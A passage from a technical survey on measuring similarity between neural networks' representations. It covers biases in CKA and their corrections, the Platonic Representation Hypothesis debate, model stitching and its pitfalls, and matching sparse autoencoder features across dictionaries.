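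Chun and colleagues also correct for sampled units, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased. Xiong and colleagues don't recommend one measure over all others, but they show that the squared centered kernel distance has an unbiased estimator. This distance is ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩, where k and h are the two networks' centered similarity functions, and each term can be estimated separately. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times Dε + ε², where D is the squared distance and ε = 1/n + 1/d_X + 1/d_Y. The complexity of the inputs does not affect this rate, so the measure is practical even for natural images.

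| Correction | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Chance similarity from width in any measure, and from the layer search if every shuffle repeats it | Similarity that comes from the inputs |
| Debiased CKA | Chance similarity from width | Small inflation from the layer search, error from sampled units |
| Squared centered kernel distance | Bias from sampling inputs and units | Dependence on the overall scale of activations, no fixed maximum |

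A calibrated score of zero means the networks are not detectably related, while a centered kernel distance of zero means their similarity tables are identical.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can score as similar because both preserve the similarities already present in their inputs. This is most likely in early layers, since they have changed the input least. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) cites Cui et al. (2022), who showed that the choice of inputs may determine the scores of early layers.

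If each network's table has a cosine of 0.8 with the table of similarities between the raw images, and the networks share nothing else, their CKA is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Shuffling would not reveal that this similarity comes from the images, because it breaks the link to the images too and gives a low threshold. Cui and colleagues correct for this by using regression to predict each network's table from the raw-image table, subtracting the prediction and comparing what remains. In this example, the remainders have a similarity of zero.

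Another control is to compare untrained networks of the same architectures on the same inputs. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this with 14 language models from eight families and 800 reasoning problems. The models' average linear CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. They conclude that training makes models diverge from a shared starting point.

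Width bias could account for much of the CKA result. With 800 inputs, the formula for independent draws gives a CKA of 0.72 at a width of 2,048 and 0.84 at 4,096, which are typical widths for models of this size. If training concentrates the variance in fewer directions, this baseline falls, and raw CKA can fall with it even if the real similarity does not. But the share of common neighbors also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, and its chance level with five neighbors is 5/799, or 0.006, at any width. Width bias therefore cannot explain why untrained models so often place the same problems close together.

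The inputs could plausibly explain this. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, and even a random transformer mixes the tokens of a text, so problems with similar wording may get similar activations. Training might reduce the similarity that comes from wording and increase the similarity that comes from meaning, and neither measure would distinguish the two. Regressing out word overlap would test this. Until that is done, the control shows that a raw score of 0.612 is no evidence of learned convergence, but it doesn't show that training reduced every kind of similarity.

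Raw CKA can also mislead in two other results from the same experiments. Usama and Chang report a score of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but with only five inputs, wide representations can score near 1 by chance. They also report 0.000 for the embedding layers and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies, but even unrelated embeddings would normally have a slightly positive raw score. The activations come from the last token of each prompt, so the score may instead be zero because all prompts end in the same token, which would leave no variation to compare.

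### Large activations and faint directions

CKA gives inputs with unusually large activations far more weight than the rest. Klabunde and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few inputs may dominate the score. For example, two unrelated layers of ten units might have a CKA of about 0.01 on 1,000 inputs. Multiplying the activations for one input by 30 in both layers raises the score to about 0.74, although the layers have only that outlier in common. Shuffling the inputs does not correct this either, because it almost always pairs the outlier with an ordinary input.

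An outlier in only one network has the opposite effect. If two layers are identical, multiplying one input's activations by 30 in one of them lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.32. A linear classifier without constant terms would still choose the same class for that input, because the change multiplies all its class scores by the same factor. Davari and colleagues reported in 2022 that, more generally, changes that don't affect a network's behavior can change CKA a lot.

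As a precaution, researchers often limit extreme values and give every input the same weight. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) clips activations at the 95th percentile and scales each input's activations to length 1 before computing debiased CKA. Researchers can also repeat the comparison without the most influential inputs, or use the nearest-neighbor score, which counts every input equally.

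CKA can also miss a change that matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt argued in 2021 that researchers should test whether a similarity measure responds to changes that affect a network's behavior. Suppose a layer has ten directions with variance 1 and an eleventh with variance 0.1, and the output depends only on the eleventh. Deleting the eleventh would ruin the network, but the CKA between the original and damaged layers would be √(10/10.01), or about 0.9995. No baseline correction can reveal this, so the experimenter also has to compare the networks' behavior.

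### Are adversarially robust networks all alike?

A retest of a well-known universality claim shows the gap between representations and behavior. Adversarial training trains an image classifier on pictures with small changes designed to fool it, each limited to a maximum size ε. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that networks trained this way learn similar representations regardless of architecture or seed, so that "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Their evidence relied heavily on CKA and one set of photographs, ImageNet.

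Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with four measures, three datasets and robustness levels from ε = 0 to ε = 3. On the full ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness, so the original finding wasn't an artifact of CKA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on the small images of CIFAR-10, only the measure based on shared neighbors correlated significantly with robustness, so the claim depended on the dataset.

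The more robust the networks were, the less often their predictions agreed on ordinary photographs. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four measures gave higher similarity scores to two networks' representations of images on which their predictions disagreed than of images on which they agreed.

They traced the disagreement to the last layer. When they replaced the final classifiers of the most robust networks with new ones, all trained the same way, the networks agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did. Agreement rose even though the new classifiers were less accurate, which usually lowers it.

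They also tested whether the networks rely on the same parts of an image. They gradually changed an unrelated picture until one network represented it almost exactly as it represented a chosen target image. The altered picture gains only the target's features that this network uses, which might include a fish's fins but not the dark water around it. If a second network also represents the picture like the target, it probably uses those features too. The networks' similarity on these pictures rose with robustness for all three datasets. Robust networks therefore share part of their mechanism, but one can't stand in for all of them.

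### Irrelevant activity that hides agreement

Scores can also be too low. If one layer's activity has ten equally strong directions, and another's has the same ten plus 990 unrelated directions of the same strength, their CKA is 10/√(10 × 1,000), or 0.1, even with unlimited inputs. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that unrelated activity could push CKA and RSA arbitrarily close to zero while part of the network's activity still carried out the same solution.

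They were training recurrent networks to differ from a reference network, so they needed a measure without this loophole. They measured the share of the reference network's activity that a linear fit from the new network can explain. In the example above, this share is 100% when predicting the smaller layer from the larger, so the extra activity doesn't lower the score. CCA also avoids the problem.

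These results also show that a seed sweep can miss solutions the task allows. In one task, networks had to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. Forty ordinary networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, all stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. Networks penalized for resembling the reference solved the task with oscillating activity instead. The forty networks therefore agreed because of how they were trained.

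Noise in the inputs can also hide agreement. For example, a language model may represent different captions of the same image quite differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) writes linear CKA as the product of the similarity between the average representations of each scene and a reliability factor for each type of model. If the underlying similarity were 0.6 and the reliabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the measured score would be only 0.38. Reliability also changes with model size, so a trend in the measured score could come from more consistent representations of captions rather than closer agreement about the scenes.

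### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on different data and tasks converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their best-known evidence is that more capable language models share more nearest neighbors with vision models. They measured this on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, using the best-matching layers of each pair of models.

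Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 vision–language pairs, drawn from three families of language models and five of vision models. Widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so the raw CKA scores expected by chance could differ greatly between pairs. They recalibrated every score, accounting for the search over layers, and measured how strongly the recalibrated scores correlated with the language models' capability.

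| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no similarity after calibration. The conclusion, called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, was that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same pattern, provided the video model was large enough.

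This result weakens the hypothesis less than the drop in CKA might suggest, because Huh and colleagues did not rely mainly on CKA. Bangachev and colleagues quote their remark that CKA "revealed a very weak trend of alignment between models". A weak trend is compatible with a raw correlation of 0.86, since a score can rise consistently but only slightly. A correlation of 0.45 is also still positive, and it is hard to estimate precisely with only three families of language models.

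### Replies to the recalibration

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself destroy a trend. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest baseline, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.30 and the highest baseline, in other layers, is 0.10. The calibrated score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model's best pair scores 0.36, but its highest baseline is 0.25, so its calibrated score is 0.11/0.75, or 0.15. If the best pair's own baseline was 0.05 in both models, its similarity above chance rose from 0.25 to 0.31 while the calibrated score fell.

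Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 language models, where calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. With the original study's preprocessing, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign when the comparison used only the middle layers or only the last layers. Calibrating the maximum is still a valid way to test whether any layers are related, but it is a poor way to compare how strongly they are related across models of different sizes. Fixing the layers in advance or using debiased CKA is better for that comparison.

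A low CKA also doesn't prove that agreement is only local. If one network's distances are a nonlinear but strictly increasing function of the other's, both networks rank all distances, short and long, in the same order, but CKA can still be low. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that, in a simplified model, two common training objectives can produce distances that differ in this way even when both learn the same relation between inputs.

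Debiased CKA does find substantial similarity between text and images. Wang and colleagues, including Isola and Cheung, who also worked on the original hypothesis, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in a caption and compared its activations with those of the vision model DINOv2 on the matching image. The score was 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt's tokens and 0.410 when they averaged over the generated text, so the choice of tokens can more than double the result. When they shuffled the image–text pairs as a control, the averaged representation lost its advantage over noisy copies of itself. The scores are well above a baseline of zero, but they come from a few models and don't show that similarity grows with capability.

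### Tests with more data and newer models

The nearest-neighbor trend survived calibration, but *Back into Plato's Cave* questions how much it means. Among 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and for an image of a car, they may include no other car. With more images, the vision model's nearest neighbor can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

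When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million images, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means that fewer than one in a hundred neighbors were shared. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not eliminate agreement in general. With one million images and k = 10, more capable language models no longer scored clearly higher. When k grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of the images, the score held steady and more capable language models still scored higher.

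*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that a fixed k in a larger collection compares the models over shorter distances, so at least part of the fall is an effect of scale. The two papers largely agree that vision and language models share coarse neighborhoods but few fine ones, but they disagree about whether to call this convergence. On ImageNet, under CKA, which is dominated by the strongest directions, the similarity between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the similarity between vision models, but under RSA, which depends on the order of all distances, it reached only 51–58%. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100–250 words.

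The trend with capability is also less certain for newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested 55 language models and found that the trend partly continued when capability was measured by text prediction or a commonsense benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, however, a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average would have.

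*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. The flattening may therefore come partly from short or noisy captions, which limit how well any language model can match the images. Separately trained vision and language models could be more similar to each other than the two halves of a model trained to align images with text, but they remained much less similar than two models of the same kind.

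## Joining and transferring parts between networks

A similarity score compares two sets of activations, but it doesn't show whether one network could use what another computes. To test this, an experimenter can feed one network's activations into the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still does the task.

The two kinds of test can disagree. In the four-photograph example, networks X and Y have a low CKA, yet Y's later layers could use X's activations perfectly once each unit is rescaled. Conversely, CKA barely changes when a layer loses a low-variance direction that later layers depend on.

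### How model stitching works

Model stitching joins the front of one trained network, the sender, to the back of another, the receiver.

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small trainable layer, the stitch, between them. It is usually linear. In a convolutional network it applies the same linear map at every position in the image, and in a transformer it applies the same map to every token.
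3. Train only the stitch, usually on the receiver's task with the correct labels.
4. Measure the combined network's error on test data and subtract the receiver's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.
5. Repeat the procedure with control senders, such as an untrained network.

If F is the sender's front, G is the receiver's back, L is the error and S is the set of permitted stitches, then

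penalty = min over s in S of L(G ∘ s ∘ F) − L(receiver).

A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by 3 points. The penalty can change when the sender and receiver are swapped, but CKA stays the same.

### Early results

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers. The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and an error of 43% on ImageNet. The senders were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both.

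| Cut after layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | On places | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% error | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%, because the networks' units have no common order. With a trained stitching layer, the first layers were interchangeable regardless of the training data. By layer 5, the error penalty was 7 points when the ImageNet network supplied the earlier layers and 22 points when the places network did, so later layers depended more on the data.

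Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the method more widely. For several architectures trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, they joined networks from two different seeds at every layer, with penalties of at most about 3 points. They could also join a network trained on ImageNet with labels to one trained without them, with a penalty of up to 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers. Replacing the early layers of a narrow network with those of a wide one improved the narrow network, but the reverse did not work. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

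Their main control was an untrained sender. It had a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not learning the task by itself. They also found that retraining all the receiver's layers can hide the difference between a trained sender and a random one, so the stitch has to be small.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, later found a result that did not fit this pattern. In small image classifiers, they could join a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy. They suggested that the stitch was giving the receiver a different representation from the one it normally gets, which still led to similar answers.

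### Success between networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases where they knew the right answer. They colored the backgrounds of handwritten digits and trained one network to recognize the digit whatever the color, and another to recognize the color whatever the digit. They then trained the stitch on images in which each digit always had the same color. With the color network as sender, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone at every layer tested.

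The color network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore used a sender trained on plain colored squares, and they used the same kind of squares to train and test the stitch. The receiver was a digit classifier with 99.0% accuracy on its own task. The combined network scored 100% at every layer, although none of these squares contained a digit.

They also replaced the sender with random vectors, drawing one for each class, adding noise to make many examples, and feeding these to the receiver through a stitch. This worked at every layer of the digit network. In an ImageNet classifier, it failed at the first two cuts, with 4% to 5% accuracy, but reached 97% at the third and 100% after that.

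Their explanation is that stitching succeeds when the sender's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class. A linear map can send ten linearly independent points to any ten targets, so it can send "red" to where the receiver represents "zero". In another experiment, they cut a digit network in two, rejoined the halves with a stitch, and trained the stitch so that the network labeled every digit as the next one. This also worked, especially in later layers, even though the activations for a 7 don't represent an 8.

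### Which controls answer the objection

A control with an untrained sender can rule out a stitch that learns the whole task, but not one that only relabels clusters the trained sender has already formed. Random layers don't sort images into clean clusters by class, so the control gives the stitch no such clusters to relabel. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes a random sender only as a measure of unwanted learning by the stitch.

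A better control is a sender trained on a different task or trained to use a different cue. If a color network and a second digit network have the same penalty, the digit network's success is not evidence of shared features. This control is most informative at early cuts. When Smith and colleagues joined an ImageNet network to a birdsong classifier, accuracy on ten classes rose from 15% at the first cut to 88% at the last, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task. In the simpler color experiments, even the earliest cut gave a false match, so cutting early is not enough by itself.

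Restricting the stitch helps only partly. Allowing only rotations prevents it from amplifying faint directions, but if each network's ten clusters are about equally far apart, a rotation can still map one network's clusters onto the other's in any order. Training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's usual activations instead of the correct labels rules out arbitrary relabeling, but it also penalizes differences that the later layers ignore.

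Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) show in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that even this kind of training can give false matches. One of their senders had learned to classify images by an added colored pixel. Ordinary stitching successfully joined it to a normal classifier at late layers, whether the training target was the label, the receiver's output or its activations. In another test, the stitch learned to use the pixels even though neither network had ever seen them.

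To correct for this, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from noise for each training image and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. They then train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to the adjusted image. If both networks rely on the same features, the receiver responds much as it would to the original. If they don't, its response is unrelated and the stitch learns the wrong map. With this training, agreement between the pixel network and the normal classifier fell to chance, while a normal classifier trained from another seed remained more compatible. They tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to check the method against.

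### Transferring a dictionary between seeds

Networks that differ only in their seed are an easier case, because the experimenter can fit the map between them without task labels. In McCann's rotation test, a sparse autoencoder from one seed of Pythia-70m was applied to eight other seeds. Its reconstruction scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. After one rotation was fitted for each pair of networks at each layer, the scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

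The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so one seed's coordinates give no hint of another's, even though the networks behave alike.

Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that two networks share features. In McCann's small transformer, the autoencoder also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a rotation that only aligned the directions of high variance could account for much of the recovery. A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers part of the shared structure, but many features do not match closely across the two networks.

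McCann also transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output. Three vectors from one Pythia seed, applied without rotation, disturbed other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original seed's. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would fix this, but reports results only for unrotated vectors.

Rotation worked less well between two stages of one training run. For an autoencoder transferred from step 3,000 to step 143,000 of a Pythia-70m run, rotation raised the score from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the autoencoder on its own checkpoint. The test covered only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

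### One interface for several language models

Separate maps for every pair of models become impractical as the number of models grows. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead connected each model to a common space with one linear map in and one out, plus two small nonlinear networks shared by all models. They trained the maps and shared networks on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, using 1.42 million matching positions in text. They then froze these parts and added OLMo-2-7B by training only its two maps.

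To test whether one model (the receiver) can use the activations of another (the sender), researchers took the sender's activation at the last token of a text, halfway through its layers, translated it, and inserted it into the receiver. The receiver's remaining layers then predicted the next token.

| Receiver | Added loss with the other four models as senders (nats) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.02 to +0.07 |
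| Qwen3-4B | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +0.03 to +0.07 |
| Falcon3-3B | −0.02 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.27 to +0.38 |

An added loss of 0.07 nats raises perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, by about 7%, and 0.38 nats raises it by about 46%. OLMo has 4,096 dimensions at this point and the common space has only 3,072, so the interface loses some information that OLMo needs.

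This is an easier test than full stitching, because only the last token's activation comes from the sender. The receiver computes the earlier tokens' activations itself, and its upper layers can use them. The inserted activation matters, since replacing it with zeros raised the loss by 4.5 to 8.7 nats. But zeros are an unusual input, so inserting the activation from an unrelated text would be a better control.

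The claim is also limited because the low losses come from models already chosen for their compatibility with Llama. Kim, Mun and Han first checked whether a linear map from each candidate to Llama could pick out the matching text among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the researchers excluded them. This does not prove that the excluded models represent text differently, because a linear fit can fail for technical reasons, such as a few very large activations.

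Transfer can also fail between related models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have the same type of architecture and the same tokenizer. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to pass activations from the smaller model to the larger one through a linear map on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

### Comparing circuits by intervention

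Without transferring parts between networks, researchers can also disable the same kind of part in each and see whether the effects match. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. In one task, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John and has to work out that John gave something to Mary. The researchers estimated how much each connection mattered, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a sentence with the names changed.

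Tigges and colleagues found that individual attention heads gained and lost their roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar across model sizes. The heads that copy the correct name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. The role of heads that suppress repeated words differed between model families. They help Pythia with this task but hurt performance in the model where researchers first described the circuit. These results support universality across size and training time within the Pythia family on simple tasks, but the study did not vary the seed or the training data.

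McCann's more recent experiment varied the seed across five small transformers that tracked nested brackets. He aligned the networks, then used the effect of disabling each of ten components in one network to predict the effects in the other four. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks behaved almost identically and shared their input and output weights. With ten components, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the four clearly did. Networks can therefore share an algorithm but divide the work differently among their parts, and a comparison that matches heads one by one could miss the shared algorithm.

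The accuracy of these estimated effects also depends on the method. On a trained Pythia-70m model, estimates from a common shortcut based on a single gradient had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects of disabling components. Averaging gradients along a path between the disabled and normal activations raised the correlation to 0.98. Tigges and colleagues used this kind of averaging.

### What success and failure imply

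A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations, after a simple map, contain enough information for the receiver's later layers to produce the right answers. To support a claim about a particular feature, the experimenter also has to show that senders without the feature fail. For curve detectors, the experimenter could disable them in the sender, retrain the stitch and check whether the penalty rises. Even then, the result only shows what information the receiver can use, and the sender may have computed that information by a different mechanism than the receiver does.

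Failure is harder to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training did not find, or the sender may be too weak. When Smith and colleagues tried to join a network trained on images with altered textures to an ImageNet classifier, the combined network reached only 49% accuracy against a target of 76%, but the sender itself scored only 56% on the altered images. A useful check is to join the receiver to itself and to a copy trained from another seed, using the same kind of map and the same amount of training. If both work and the new sender fails despite doing its own task well, the failure is evidence of a real difference between the networks, at least for maps of that kind.

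## Matching features from separately trained sparse dictionaries

Stitching tests a whole layer at once, so it can't show whether two networks share a particular feature. Comparing single units doesn't work well either, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to both French text and legal citations may have no counterpart in a network that represents the two with different groups of units. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on each network to break its activations into a dictionary of more specific features, and then match features between the two dictionaries. The main difficulty is that even two dictionaries trained on the same network have many features that don't match.

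### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the layer it describes. From a vector of activations h it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns h into a long list z of nonnegative numbers, one per feature, and the nonlinear function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its number in z and adds the results to reconstruct h. Each column is the direction of one feature, usually with length 1. For example, the reconstruction of a language model's activations at the word "Seine" might be 4 times a direction for French words plus 2 times a direction for rivers.

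Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × R(z), where R is a penalty that keeps z sparse. In the original version, σ is ReLU and R is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries of z. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A dictionary can hold far more features than the layer has units because only a few features are active on any one input.

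### Two ways to match features

If both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, a researcher can compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Many researchers count 0.7 or more as a match. Similarities this high rarely occur by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in a layer of 768 units, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14.

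Directions from different networks cannot be compared without a map between them, such as McCann's rotation. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) point out in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that distant layers of one network have a similar problem. Instead of comparing directions, they describe each feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly, and compare two features using a single layer's activations at those tokens.

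To match features across models, researchers usually correlate their activations. They run both networks on the same text, record every feature's activation at every token, and look for pairs that rise and fall together. This works for networks of any width, but the two networks' tokens have to correspond. The sample also has to be large, because a feature that fires on only one token in the sample correlates perfectly with any feature in the other network that fires only on that token.

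Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that cosine similarity and firing together can disagree completely as criteria for matching features, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, each dictionary might have one feature for a direction in questions and another for the same direction in statements. One dictionary's question feature and the other's statement feature then have a cosine similarity of 1 but never fire together. Two features at right angles may also always fire together. Neither criterion shows whether two features have the same effect on the output, which Suvorikova and colleagues treat as a third kind of similarity.

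### How the rule, the threshold and the dictionary size change the count

In nearest matching, each feature in dictionary A takes its most similar feature in B, so several features can share a counterpart. In one-to-one matching, each feature in B can serve only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose two features from each dictionary have these cosine similarities:

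| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With nearest matching, A1 and A2 both match B1, so 100% of A's features pass a threshold of 0.7. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and only 50% pass. Real dictionaries of the same size seldom show a gap this large. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the sets of features matched under the two rules overlapped by 98%.

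Splitting is a bigger problem for any rule that pairs single features. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for the names of months, while the other has four features with the same direction, each covering three months and a quarter of the squared activation. A formula from Suvorikova and colleagues gives an activation similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5, between the whole feature and each part. At a threshold of 0.7, the feature counts as missing, although the four parts together reproduce it exactly. Their method avoids this by spreading each feature's activity over several counterparts and reporting the fraction that goes to each.

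The criterion can change the count by a factor of thirty. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately. For one type of dictionary on the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pick the same counterpart | Both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7 |
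|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Picking the same counterpart is weak evidence that the paired features are the same. One such pair, with a similarity below 0.2, matched a feature for the word "average" with one for mathematical formatting. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared starting weights.

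When two dictionaries differ in size, the percentage of features that match depends on which dictionary is the denominator. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the features for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. For the first model, that is about 3,000 features, which is 2.3% of the size of the largest dictionary. A larger dictionary can therefore contain matches for most of a smaller one's features and still have a low match rate itself.

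### Two dictionaries of the same network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions matched the same feature in the other dictionary, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

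They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. About 35% of features appeared in none of the eight other dictionaries. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so the chance must vary widely between features. At least one of the missing features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict from that description when it would fire.

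### Which features reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears in separately trained dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

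The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The layers and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues required agreement only between decoder directions.

Stable features carried most of the information the model used. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and fed what was left back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, but removing them still hurt the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones.

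Even unstable features share some structure across dictionaries, since the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also captured most of the variation among another's. These directions filled a smaller part of the layer's space, with an effective rank of about 60% of its dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Some of that gap may arise because there are far fewer unstable features.

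Separately trained autoencoders can recover the same subspace even when they learn different features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were spread throughout the space and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many other sets of directions in the plane describe the activations about as well, and each seed leads to a different set. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with groups of units in image classifiers. If a feature in one model has no match in another, a researcher should also check whether the models share the subspace around it.

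### Sparsity, training time and crowding

The type of autoencoder and the number of active features both affect stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. One of them, JumpReLU, learns a separate cutoff for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
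| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
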